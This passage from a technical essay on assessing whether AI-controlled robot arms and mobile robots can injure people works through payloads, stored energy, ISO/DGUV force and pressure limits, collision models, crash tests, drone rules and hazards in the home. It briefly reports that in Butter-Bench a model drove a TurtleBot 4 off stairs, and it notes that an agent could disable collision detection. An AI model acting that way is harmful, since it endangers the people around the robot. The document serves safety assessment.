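In ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the standard for industrial robots, the payload includes the gripper as well as the object in it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also counts the attached tool as part of the robot system. A detachable gripper therefore belongs in $m_L$, not $M$, and the assessor has to make sure it isn't left out of both.

Testing without a payload is an easy mistake to make because the test is simpler. For the desk arm, it would give an effective mass of 4 kg and an energy of 2 J at 1 m/s, both a fifth too low. The error can be much larger on an arm built for heavy loads. Under the ISO/TS 15066 rule, the rated payload raises the UR10e's effective mass from 15 kg to 27.5 kg. Svarny and colleagues ran their impact tests without a payload, so a loaded arm could well exceed their highest readings.

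The rated payload is the load the manufacturer supports, but the motors may be able to lift more, particularly with the arm folded. If the agent decides what to pick up, the assessor should find out the most the arm can lift.

Weight is only part of what matters about a payload. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asks whether a "wimpy" robot is still acceptable when its job is to handle a knife. The desk arm has the same speed, mass and force whether it holds a sponge or a scalpel, so the assessor also has to note any edges, points, hot surfaces and harmful contents. The standard for industrial robots doesn't cover loads dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal, so compliance with it is little evidence that an arm carrying a pan of boiling water is safe.

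The arm can also let go. An object of mass $m$ that falls from height $h$ lands with energy

$$E = mgh$$

where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². A 1 kg object dropped from 1 m lands with 9.8 J, almost four times the energy of the desk arm's collision at 1 m/s. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s would cut its collision energy by a factor of 16 and leave the drop exactly as it was. If the arm lets go in the middle of a horizontal swing at 1 m/s, the object lands about 45 cm farther out, so a person beyond the reach of the arm may still be within range of its payload.

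### Stored energy

A machine can store energy before it moves, as a raised arm does, and switching it off may release that energy. If a power cut lets the desk arm's 8 kg of moving parts sink by an average of 10 cm, gravity releases about 7.8 J, three times the energy of the collision at 1 m/s. Friction in the joints would absorb some of that, and brakes may hold the arm up, but the assessor has to cut the power to find out. The gripper needs the same check, because some grippers hold on when the power fails and others open.

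Springs store energy too. A spring of stiffness $k$ stretched by a distance $x$ holds $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, so a 1,000 N/m spring stretched by 10 cm holds 5 J. Some arms use springs to balance their own weight, and these arms may jump upwards when they release a heavy object.

Batteries hold far more energy. A 50 watt-hour battery, about the size of a laptop's, stores 180,000 J. This figure shouldn't be compared with collision energies, because a damaged battery releases its energy mostly as heat, fire and gas. The battery needs a separate assessment as a burn and fire hazard, which should cover whether the agent can change how the battery charges or keep a stalled motor running until it overheats.

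ISO's standard for industrial robots has separate clauses on position holding, loss of power, hazardous energy and movement without drive power. An emergency stop that only cuts the power can create problems in several of these areas at once.

### Instruments and where to use them

Data sheets are a good place to start, mainly because they show which limits to test. The word "collaborative" on a brochure is less useful. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can qualify as collaborative. A technical report on force testing, summarized by StandICT.eu, also warns against treating a force-limited robot as safe "out of the box".

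Some of the measurements need only ordinary equipment. A scale can weigh the payload and any removable part. The robot's joint sensors are a convenient way to measure speed, and a video with a ruler in the frame is a useful independent check. At 240 frames a second, a point moving at 1 m/s travels about 4 mm between frames. A hand-held force gauge can measure a slow, steady push.

Measuring an impact requires a special gauge, because the force can peak and fall within a fraction of a second. Svarny and colleagues used one with a spring as stiff as the back of a hand and a rubbery pad in place of the soft tissue. The gauge measures up to 500 N, with an error of no more than 3 N. Its stiffness has to match that of the body part, since the same blow produces a higher peak force on a stiffer gauge.

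ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) covers how to use such devices. It has separate methods for impacts and for pinching and crushing. For impacts, the tester can use a gauge whose measuring part moves when struck, or use a fixed gauge and convert the reading. ISO wrote the document for professional settings but allows the methods to be used for consumer robots where they fit. The document doesn't cover friction, shearing or falls, so a good gauge reading doesn't rule out those hazards.

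Pressure readings also need a stated contact area and are close to useless without one. Ferraro and colleagues found two minimum areas in the Class I force test, 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another. A 50 N push produces 100 N/cm² on the smaller area and 50 N/cm² on the larger.

When time is limited, testing more places is better than repeating the same test. When Svarny and colleagues repeated a UR10e impact at the same place and speed, the readings typically differed by only a newton or so, while moving to another place could double the force. Using nine positions and three speeds for each arm, they predicted the forces at the other positions without underestimating any by more than 10%. Those predictions apply only to downward blows from one part of each arm at up to 0.4 m/s. The UR10e's base joint alone could swing the tip at nearly seven times that speed, with about 46 times the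 energy.

They also discarded every reading above 500 N because those readings were beyond the gauge's range. That was reasonable for fitting a formula, but an assessor looking for the worst case should keep those readings and repeat the impacts with a gauge that can measure them.

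## How much contact injures a person

To judge whether an arm that can push with 50 N is weak enough to be safe, one has to know what 50 N does to a body. Official rules define "weak enough" in three ways. ISO publishes force and pressure limits for each part of the body, and it also defines a class of industrial robots that are weak by design. Aviation authorities set weight and energy limits for drones.

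The ISO limits mark the start of pain or minor injury, so a robot that stays below them is very unlikely to cause the grade 3 injuries at issue in the argument from hardware limits. The drone rules allow much harder impacts. All of these rules work best for blunt surfaces and healthy adults, and they are little help when the robot holds a knife or the person is a child.

### Free contact and clamping

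When a robot bumps someone's arm in open space, the arm moves away and the contact is soon over. This is free contact, which the standards call transient. If the robot presses the arm against a table, the arm can't move away. This is clamping contact, which the standards call quasi-static. ISO distinguishes the two by whether the body part can "recoil or retract" from the moving part.

Clamping a body part is usually worse than hitting one that is free to move. A trapped body part has to absorb energy that would otherwise go into moving it, and the motors can keep squeezing after the initial impact. A slow robot may therefore be harmless in open space but dangerous next to a wall.

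In July 2022 a chess-playing robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that the boy had hurried his move without giving the robot time to respond, and the robot grabbed him. Adults had to free his finger. No language model was involved. The robot didn't need to move fast to cause the injury, because it had trapped the finger.

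A broken finger is below grade 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the grade at which an injury counts as serious. An assessor who considered only serious injuries could therefore have approved a robot that broke a child's finger.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) advises designers to prevent clamping where they can and otherwise to confine it to the hands and arms. It also says that a trapped person must always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

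### Why force, pressure and energy each need a limit

A pressure limit protects the skin and the tissue just beneath it from edges and corners. A large padded surface can press hard on deeper tissue, or knock someone over, while the pressure at any one point stays low, so a robot also needs a force limit. Under DGUV's guidance, a robot fails if it exceeds either limit.

The two limits also interact. DGUV (2019) hypothesizes that pain begins at a lower force when the contact area is smaller. If so, a force that people tolerate from a flat plate may hurt when it comes from the plate's corner.

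Energy is useful for collisions because an assessor can calculate it from mass and speed before anything touches a gauge. The force it produces depends on the stiffness of the body part. If tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, absorbing an energy $E$ produces a peak force of

$$F = \sqrt{2kE}$$

With the stiffness values DGUV gives for test equipment, absorbing 1 J produces a force of about 220 N on the chest, 390 N on the hand and 550 N on the forehead. A single energy limit for the whole body would therefore have to be very low to protect the head.

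ISO's draft standard *Safety of machinery* proposes limits on all three quantities for contact with machines in general. For its gentlest group of impacts, it allows 0.18 J per square centimetre, with a minimum contact area of 0.8 cm². The desk arm has 0.16 J at 0.25 m/s. If all of that energy went into the minimum area, it would come to 0.20 J per square centimetre, slightly above the proposed limit. The draft covers contact up to the shoulders, but not the head.

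### Pain, minor injury and serious injury

ISO's pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a metal surface against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. Ferraro and colleagues describe the surface as flat, with rounded edges and an area of 1.4 cm².

For each place, DGUV took the third quartile of the results as the limit. About three quarters of the participants would therefore have begun to feel pain at or below that limit. The limits mark roughly where pain starts, so a contact within them can still hurt.

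The force limits come instead from a review of 180 publications, in which researchers looked for forces that would cause less than a grade 1 injury, the mildest on the scale. DGUV considers the results conservative. For free contact, it doubles both the force and pressure limits everywhere except the head, because the literature suggests that people can tolerate at least twice as much in a short impact.

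These limits are more exact than the evidence for them justifies. Another DGUV document says that the existing limits in ISO/TS 15066 came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. This claim seems too broad for the pressure limits, given the Mainz study. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, distinguishes values verified in volunteer studies from those taken only from the literature. It has also calculated new limits from tests on more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for pinches.

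ISO warned in 2016 that it expected the old limits to change, but *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* reports that the 2025 standard adopted them unchanged.

None of these limits marks where serious injury begins, and researchers can't find that point by injuring volunteers. Cadaver and animal experiments are a poor substitute, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, because they often use loads high enough to kill. The evidence is therefore weakest for injuries worse than a bruise but not fatal, which include grade 3.

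The limits are still useful because a robot that stays below them under any command is very unlikely to seriously injure a healthy adult by blunt contact. If a robot exceeds the chest limit by 10%, it is not necessarily dangerous, but its assessor needs other evidence that it is safe.

### Limits for each part of the body

The table shows DGUV's limits, which ISO/TS 15066 adopted, and the stiffness values for test equipment. Where DGUV gives several pressure limits for a body region, the table shows the lowest.

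| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Free-contact force (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 | no higher limit | 150 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | no higher limit | 75 |
| Neck | 150 | 140 | 300 | 50 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160 | 420 | 35 |
| Chest | 140 | 120 | 280 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 220 | 10 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 360 | 25 |
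| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190 | 300 | 30 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 180 | 320 | 40 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190 | 280 | 75 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 220 | 440 | 50 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 210 | 260 | 60 |

The limits are now in an annex to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the industrial robot standard that covers complete installations. ISO labels the annex "informative", meaning it is guidance, not a requirement. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, since 7 September 2026 a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the essential safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive that the standard covers.

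The table is easy to misuse for the head, because DGUV gives clamping limits for the skull and face but also tells designers to arrange the workplace so that the robot cannot touch the head at all, even in foreseeable misuse. If designers can't fully ensure this, they have to keep such contacts to a minimum and measure them. The eyes and larynx must never be a point of contact.

This advice works when an engineer has set the robot's path in advance. An agent that chooses the path itself may send the arm anywhere it can reach, so the assessor has to use the limits for the most vulnerable body part within reach. For a desk arm, that is probably the face of someone leaning over it.

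### From a force limit to a speed limit

An impact gauge measures force directly, but a calculation can show in advance which speeds might injure someone. ISO/TS 15066 models a free collision as two masses with a spring between them. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* gives the derivation.

A part of the robot with effective mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ and hits a body part with effective mass $m_H$, which is at rest. The tissue between them compresses like a spring. At the moment of greatest compression, the robot and the body part are moving together at a speed $v_*$. Momentum is conserved, so

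$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*$$

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

Here $\mu$ is the combined effective mass of the collision, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The model assumes that all of the missing energy is in the compressed tissue. A spring of stiffness $k$ that pushes back with force $F$ holds $F^2/2k$, so

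$$\frac{F^2}{2k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

If $F$ is the force limit for the body part, $v$ is the highest speed that stays within it.

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives a clamping limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The free-contact limit is twice the clamping limit, or 280 N. The desk arm's effective mass is 5 kg with its usual 1 kg payload, so $\mu$ is 4.4 kg and the highest speed is

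$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{4.44 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.84 \text{ m/s}$$

With a 5 kg payload, the arm's effective mass rises to 9 kg and the limit falls to about 0.65 m/s.

These speeds apply only under conditions that a worst-case command may violate. One condition is that the contact area is large enough. The free-contact pressure limit for the most sensitive part of the chest is 240 N/cm², so a 280 N blow has to spread evenly over at least 1.2 cm² to stay within it. A corner of the gripper could easily have a smaller contact area.

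The speed in the formula is also relative to the person, so the robot's physical limits restrict only the arm's contribution to it. If a person leans towards the desk arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm can move at only 0.34 m/s before the collision exceeds the limit.

The speed limit is much lower for the face than for the chest. With the 65 N force limit, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a head of about 4 kg, the desk arm would have to stay below roughly 0.16 m/s. A command that is acceptable when the arm is level with someone's chest may therefore be too fast if they bend down and their face is in its path.

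A trapped body part cannot move away, which has the same effect in the formula as making $m_H$ very large, so the combined mass $\mu$ equals $m_R$. Assessors disagree about which force limit to use for the impact at the start of clamping. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies a limit of 280 N to the back of the hand for the first half second and 140 N after that. For the desk arm, the highest allowed speed against a trapped hand is 0.46 m/s with the 280 N limit and 0.23 m/s with the 140 N limit.

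*ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper about the specification of the same name, traces this disagreement to an inconsistency in the specification and sets out four ways to interpret it. It also describes the specification's collision model as simplified and inaccurate. For a worst-case argument, the lower speed is the safer choice.

### What happened in crash tests

These speed limits are cautious if the aim is only to prevent serious injury. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) reports tests for such injury in which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) drove a 14 kg robot arm into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 m/s. The readings for the head, neck and chest were all in the lowest quarter of the best band used in European car safety ratings.

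The researchers then hit a simplified dummy head with industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the estimated chance of a grade 3 or worse head injury was at most about 0.15%. For the heaviest robot, the chance rose to 1.2% at 2.9 m/s and 3.6% at 3.7 m/s.

The collision formula explains why a robot weighing more than two tonnes could do so little harm. As $m_R$ grows, $\mu$ approaches the mass of the head and the force levels off. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by an enormous robot to running into a wall at the same speed. They calculate that a robot with an effective mass of 17 kg produces 90% of the maximum force.

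By the same formula, the desk arm's 5 kg produces about 75% of the maximum force. Making a robot lighter is therefore not very effective at protecting the head in free contact, unless the robot is very light. Lowering its speed works better, because halving the speed halves the force.

The researchers also tested the 14 kg arm on a volunteer, at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and 1.5 m/s on the head. He was not injured. If the arm had an effective mass of about 4 kg, as it did in the dummy tests, the spring model predicts a force of around 800 N on the chest. That is nearly three times the 280 N limit, which suggests that the limit has a wide margin for a healthy adult, although a test on one volunteer can't establish the margin for other people.

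A robot can also break facial bones even when the figures for head injury are low. Those figures rely mainly on the Head Injury Criterion, which car engineers use to predict severe injuries from how sharply the head accelerates. Haddadin and colleagues conclude that it is the wrong measure for robots. In simulations with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, heavy robots broke facial bones at 0.5 to 1 m/s, while the forehead withstood impacts of up to about 2 m/s. Only some facial fractures count as serious injuries.

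The results changed drastically when the researchers used their measurements to simulate robots hitting a clamped head, which could not move away. The upper jaw breaks at about 0.66 kN. At 2 m/s, the lightest arm, which weighs 14 kg, exerted 1.2 kN on it, and the heaviest robot exerted 23.6 kN. A large robot could kill a person by clamping their head or chest. At 1 m/s, the lightest arm caused none of the injuries the researchers examined, although it exerted 0.6 kN on the jaw, close to the breaking force.

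A robot arm's weight matters far more when the person it hits is trapped. A light arm and a heavy one may be similarly dangerous to a head in open space, but only the light one has much chance of being safe where it could pin the head against a wall.

Even a light, slow arm has one especially dangerous pose. When an arm is almost straight, a small torque at the elbow can push the hand outwards with great force, much as straightening a bent knee can lift a heavy weight. If the elbow joint applies a torque $\tau$ and lies a distance $h$ from the straight line between the shoulder and the hand, the force along that line is

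$$F = \frac{\tau}{h}$$

An elbow torque of 10 N·m produces a force of 100 N when the elbow is 10 cm out of line, and about 670 N when it is 1.5 cm out. A force of 670 N is enough to break the upper jaw if the head is against a wall. In theory, the force rises without limit as the arm straightens, though in practice the arm or its mounting would bend. Haddadin and colleagues found that their 14 kg arm could break the jaw if it made contact in the last 27 cm before it was straight.

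Collision detection, in which the robot senses unexpected resistance and stops, reduced that danger zone to about 2 cm in the same analysis. It did not help with fast free impacts on the head, which ended within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the motors could respond. Soft padding did help with such impacts. Detection also depends on the control system, so an assessor can count on it only if the agent cannot disable it. Force measurements of a small arm should include the nearly straight pose.

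### Class I robots

Class I is ISO's simplest definition of a weak industrial robot. It limits the arm's moving mass to 10 kg, its speed to 250 mm/s and its force to 50 N, all measured at the arm's full capability. A Class I arm stays within these limits without relying on any safety function, so the definition suits the argument from hardware limits.

The force limit is tied to the Mainz study. Ferraro and colleagues point out that 50 N is below the limit for every part of the body, and the lowest in the table is 65 N, for the face. The pressure comparison depends on whether the minimum contact area is 0.5 or 1 cm². With the smaller area, the highest pressure is 100 N/cm², just under the lowest limit of 110 N/cm². Ferraro and colleagues, who worked from the final drafts, ask for clarification.

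If a manufacturer relies on the larger area, a robot could pass the test with a 50 N push over 1 cm² and still have a corner of 0.3 cm². The same push through that corner would produce 167 N/cm², which is above the limit for the head, neck, chest and abdomen. An assessor can avoid this problem by measuring the smallest part of the arm that could touch someone.

It is also unclear whether the 50 N limit covers impacts. The standard doesn't clearly define clamping force, and Ferraro and colleagues think it can reasonably be read as the force of a slow, sustained squeeze. On that reading, a blow could exceed 50 N without violating the limit. By the spring model, an arm with 10 kg of moving mass and no payload, moving at 250 mm/s, would hit a trapped hand with about 150 N, or the face with about 100 N if the head is free to move. Both forces exceed the strictest pain limits but are well below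 the 660 N that breaks an upper jaw.

The 250 mm/s limit probably has more to do with giving people time to move away than with injury. It matches the "reduced speed" that ISO requires of stronger robots in some situations. Haddadin and colleagues say an earlier edition of the standard set the same limit so that people could avoid contact, and they found it needlessly strict for blunt impacts.

Class I status is therefore good evidence that a bare, blunt arm won't seriously injure a healthy adult. It is much weaker evidence about a finished robot, because ISO's definition of an industrial robot excludes the tool at the end of the arm. The desk arm isn't in Class I if it can move at 1 m/s, even though its 8 kg of moving parts are within the mass limit.

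### Weight and energy limits for drones

Drones fly much faster than a desk arm moves, and aviation authorities have chosen different limits for them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted rules in 2021 for flying small drones over people, and the EU adopted its drone product classes in 2019. The table gives the main limits as adopted, which may have been amended since.

| Category | Main limit | In joules |
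|---|---|---|
| FAA Category 1 | 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less, including everything on board | no energy limit |
| FAA Category 2 | less injury than a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds | 14.9 |
| FAA Category 3 | less injury than a rigid object would cause by transferring 25 foot-pounds | 33.9 |
| EU class C0 | under 250 g and no faster than 19 m/s | no energy limit |
| EU class C1 | under 900 g, or less than 80 J transmitted to a person's head; no faster than 19 m/s | 80, if the maker uses the energy option |

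Drones in all three of these FAA categories must also have no exposed rotating parts that would cut human skin. A 200 g drone with bare blades therefore doesn't qualify for Category 1, even though it is light enough. The EU's looser rules require manufacturers to design propellers to limit injury.

The FAA's energy figures limit a drone's effect on a person, not its kinetic energy, so a flexible drone that crumples on impact may carry more than 14.9 J and still qualify for Category 2. The weight limits are simpler but less informative because they don't account for speed. A 250 g drone flying at 19 m/s has about 45 J of kinetic energy.

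Even the FAA's 14.9 J is much higher than the limits for industrial robots. The 280 N limit for the chest corresponds to 1.6 J absorbed by the tissue, and the 65 N limit for the face to about 0.03 J. ISO is trying to prevent pain and minor injury to people who may work next to a robot all day, whereas drone regulators accept that a rare crash may hurt someone.

A drone's category may therefore not rule out serious injury. Haddadin and colleagues summarize drop tests with cadaver heads in which impacts of 50 to 100 J caused skull fractures of grade 2 or 3. Fractures were unusual below 50 J, but another experiment they cite fractured a forehead at 37 J. The EU's 80 J option falls inside the range where grade 3 injuries occurred. The comparison is rough because a drone and a hard floor load the head differently, but it still shows that a C1 label doesn't establish premise 3.

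### How a sharp tool defeats a force limit

Suppose a Class I arm picks up a tool with a pointed tip of 0.01 cm², or one square millimetre, and pushes with its full 50 N. The pressure is

$$\frac{50 \text{ N}}{0.01 \text{ cm}^2} = 5{,}000 \text{ N/cm}^2$$

The highest clamping limit in DGUV's table is 300 N/cm², for the pad of the forefinger. The hand's lowest limit is 190 N/cm². To stay within it over a contact area of 1 mm², the arm could push with no more than 1.9 N, about the weight of a 200 g object. Few useful arms are that weak, and the tool's weight alone might exceed the limit.

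According to DGUV's 2019 study, the pressure limits are for "semi-sharp" surfaces. A knife or scalpel is outside that range. Once a point breaks the skin, the severity of the injury depends on how deep the point goes and what it reaches, and a pain threshold measured with a rounded piece of metal does not indicate either.

*Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) used biological tissue to test sharp tools that a robot held or carried. Some of the stab wounds in a leg of pork would have been deep enough to kill a person. In a test on a silicone block, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s drove a kitchen knife in by 35 mm. Class I allows that speed, but the force reached 220 N, more than four times the Class I limit. Collision detection made the cuts shallower, so it can help more with stabbing than with a fast blow to the head.

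For an agent that can pick things up, the force limit is therefore only as good as the control over what is within reach.

### People missing from the data

The Mainz participants were healthy adults, and other research hasn't covered the people that study left out. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes a later pain study of 90 men that tested only 15 places on the body. Haddadin and colleagues warn that their fracture data vary widely and can't be applied to children or elderly people. A contact that a typical participant would barely have noticed could seriously injure someone with brittle bones or a bleeding disorder.

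ISO's industrial standard is restricted in the same way, since it is written for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults (ISO, 2025). The part that sets the body limits also excludes healthcare and consumer products. An assessor who uses the limits in a school, a home or a hospital is applying them to people ISO did not have in mind.

*Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes tests in which a 200 kg mobile robot hit a child dummy fixed to a wall at 2 and 6 km/h. The researchers used measures of head, neck and chest injury because a pain limit for an adult's chest is of little use when the robot's bumper is level with a child's head. At 6 km/h, a brisk walk, the robot has about 280 J of kinetic energy.

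The 29 places in the Mainz study also leave out the eyes and the front of the throat. DGUV's instruction is never to touch them, which gives no force limit to test a robot against. There is also little data on contact in which the body part is free to move, since experiments have usually held it still to create the worst case. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) began to fill this gap by testing impactors of different shapes, masses and speeds on pigs' feet, as substitutes for human hands. These experiments are preliminary, and they can't measure when contact starts to hurt.

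## How people and surroundings change the answer

A robot's speed and mass limit how hard it can hit someone, but not the harm it can cause by switching on a stove or stopping where someone is about to step. People and objects near a robot have energy from their height, movement, heat or the mains supply, and a weak push in the right place can release it.

The desk arm carries 2.5 J at 1 m/s, about as much as a 1 kg bag of flour that has fallen 25 cm. If the arm knocks over a kettle of hot water, the water can scald someone even though the arm's own energy is low. The same arm can therefore pass a safety assessment in one room and fail it in another, so the assessor must check the people, surfaces and objects in each room.

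### Who is within reach

The contact limits come from tests on healthy adults, and children differ from adults in size and behavior as well as strength. A toddler's head may be level with a table top, and a toddler's fingers fit into gaps too small for an adult's. Children also climb on furniture and treat machines as toys, so they may get within reach of a robot arm that adults would avoid.

A push too weak to hurt can still knock someone over. Take a person who stands stiffly and doesn't step back. A steady push at height $h$ starts to topple them when it exceeds

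$$F = \frac{m g d}{h}$$

where $m$ is the person's mass and $d$ is the horizontal distance from their centre of mass to the edge of their feet. For a 70 kg adult pushed backwards at a height of 1.3 m, with a $d$ of 9 cm, this is about 47 N. For a 15 kg child pushed at 70 cm, with a $d$ of 5 cm, it is about 10 N.

Most adults would take a step to steady themselves if a robot pushed them, and the push would have to last long enough to carry them past the point of balance. A frail person may not manage the step, so a 50 N push from a Class I robot may still knock them down, even though it is below the pain limit for every part of the body.

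Someone who is asleep can't step back or pull away. Most contact pins them between the robot and the mattress, and it may go on for a long time before anyone notices. Force can also be the wrong thing to measure. A half-kilogram cushion presses down with only 5 N, but it could suffocate a baby if a robot arm laid it over the baby's face.

People who work with a robot every day learn where it goes. Visitors and night cleaners have had no chance to learn this, and people with dementia may never learn it. *Floor Cleaners as Helper Pets* describes a robot vacuum cleaner designed for people with late-stage dementia in two Danish care homes. The designers made it look like an orange striped cat and gave it movements that were easy to see and predict, so it would not frighten or trip anyone.

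Most residents tried to play with the robot, and only one rejected it. Others ignored it because they were busy or it was outside their field of view, and the designers concluded that residents might still trip over it. The disguise may also be dangerous, since a frail person who bends down to stroke a moving robot could easily lose their balance.

### Tripping over a robot

A low robot can cause serious injury if someone trips over it. If a 70 kg person trips and their centre of mass drops by 0.9 m, the fall releases about 620 J. The TurtleBot 4, the wheeled robot from *Butter-Bench*, weighs 3.9 kg and drives at 0.31 m/s in its safe mode, according to its specifications. Its kinetic energy at that speed is about 0.2 J, less than a three-thousandth of the energy of the fall.

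Only part of the 620 J reaches the hip. Palanca, Perilli and Martelli (2020), in *Body Anthropometry and Bone Strength Conjointly Determine the Risk of Hip Fracture*, used a standard estimate of the energy of a sideways fall:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{7}{20}\,m\right)\left(2.72\sqrt{H_b}\right)^2$$

Here $m$ is the person's mass in kilograms and $H_b$ is their height in metres. The first bracket is the share of the body's mass that acts on the hip, and the second is the speed at which the hip lands. The hip of a 70 kg person who is 1.65 m tall lands at about 3.5 m/s, with about 150 J of kinetic energy.

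The researchers made this calculation for ten elderly people who had donated their bodies. They subtracted the energy that each donor's soft tissue would have absorbed in a fall, then dropped a weight with the remaining energy onto the donor's thigh bone. On average, the fall had 172 J of energy and the soft tissue would have absorbed 122 J, leaving 50 J for the bone. Seven of the ten bones broke, and breaking them took an average of 18 J. The person's own fall therefore supplies more than enough energy to break the bone, and the robot's 0.2 J makes no difference.

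Bone density, the usual basis for diagnosing osteoporosis, correctly predicted the outcome for only seven of the ten bones Palanca and colleagues tested. One bone with normal density broke under a 14 J impact, while one with very low density survived 11 J. These results are a reason to be cautious about deciding in advance who is at risk, although the sample was small and the researchers estimated the soft tissue's share from body measurements.

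A hip fracture counts as grade 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, so a trip can cause the kind of injury that premise 3 rules out. Falls cause more than 95% of hip fractures, according to *Hip Fractures* (Luo, 2025), a review of the medical and engineering research. Between 10% and 24% of patients die within a year, though some would have died anyway, since many are old and ill. Fewer than half of the survivors regain their previous independence.

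Even a rug can trip someone. *Slipping and tripping* (Rosen, Mack and Noonan, 2013) estimated that US emergency departments treated about 38,000 people aged 65 or over each year between 2001 and 2008 for falls involving rugs and carpets. Nearly three quarters of the falls happened at home.

*Recording of Falls in Elderly Fallers in Northern Greece* covers 150 older people who reported 304 falls over 12 months. More than 60% of the falls happened at night, and the most common cause people gave was slipping or tripping on an object. These figures don't show how often people would trip over a robot, because homes contain far more rugs than robots. But a robot, unlike a rug, may have moved since the lights went out.

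Lowering the robot's speed does little to prevent tripping, because people can trip over a robot parked in a dark hallway. It helps more to keep the robot out of bedrooms and corridors at night, or to give it a fixed parking place away from where people walk. The agent can ignore either arrangement unless something physical, such as a closed door, enforces it.

### Walls, doors and stairs

The assessor has to use the clamping limits wherever the robot could press someone against a solid surface. A practical way to find these places is to switch off the robot's arm and move it by hand through its whole reach, noting where a person's hand, arm or head would fit between it and something fixed. Even at a desk in the middle of a room, a heavy chair pushed up to the desk can act as a wall.

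Surroundings can also multiply a robot's force, and a door is the most common example. Suppose a robot pushes a door with 50 N at a point 80 cm from the hinge, while someone's finger is in the gap 2 cm from the hinge. The door works as a lever, and the force on the finger is up to

$$50 \times \frac{0.80}{0.02} = 2{,}000 \text{ N}$$

Some of this force would bend the door, but the limit for clamping a hand is 140 N. The robot has stayed within its own force limit, and a force gauge on its bumper would read 50 N, which would not show the danger to the hand.

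Stairs turn a slow robot into a falling weight. If the TurtleBot 4 falls 2.5 m, roughly the height of one storey, it lands with

$$E = mgh = 3.945 \times 9.8 \times 2.5 \approx 97 \text{ J}$$

which is about 500 times its energy when it drives at 0.31 m/s. With the 9 kg payload that its specifications allow, the figure is about 320 J. Even without a payload, that may be enough to fracture the skull of someone below.

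A straight drop is the worst case. A robot that tumbles down ordinary stairs loses energy on each step, and railings would normally stop a base 34 cm wide from going over the side of a landing. The assessor can use a lower figure if the building has nowhere the robot could fall straight down, such as an open landing or a balcony without railings.

The robot's base has sensors that detect drops, but according to iRobot they are only at the front. By default, the software therefore limits how far the base can reverse and keeps it slow enough to stop when the sensors detect an edge. The setting that raises its top speed removes both protections. Another removes only the limit on reversing, so the robot could back over an edge at its normal speed. Trossen Robotics' default configuration for its version of the base also turns off the automatic reflexes.

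In *Butter-Bench*, a model drove a TurtleBot 4 off the edge of some stairs, so the assessor should assume that the robot will reach any stairs that aren't physically blocked off. People on the stairs are in more danger than people below. Someone who trips over the robot at the top and falls 2.5 m loses about 1,700 J of potential energy.

### Objects that release energy

Pressing a light switch with 5 N over 5 mm takes 0.025 J. If the same press turns on a 2 kW cooking ring, the ring gives off 120,000 J in the first minute. That energy comes from the mains, so the robot's size has no effect on it.

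For each object within reach, the assessor can ask what would happen if the robot pushed it, turned it, opened it, dropped it or carried it somewhere else:

- A jug holding half a litre of boiling water is light enough for the desk arm's 1 kg payload. The water has about 130,000 J more heat than it would at body temperature, enough to scald someone badly.
- A gas tap may need only a quarter turn. Opening it without lighting the gas is more dangerous than lighting it.
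- Some cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and each bottle may be safe until the robot pours from the second one.
- Medicines are dangerous in the wrong hands or the wrong dose. A cap that children can't open is no protection if an arm opens it and puts the bottle down.
- A locked door or a gate may be all that keeps a toddler away from a staircase or a swimming pool.

In the last two cases, the robot removes something that kept people away from an existing hazard, and the injury may happen hours later, after the robot has been switched off. Someone watching the robot for accidents during a test would probably miss such an injury.

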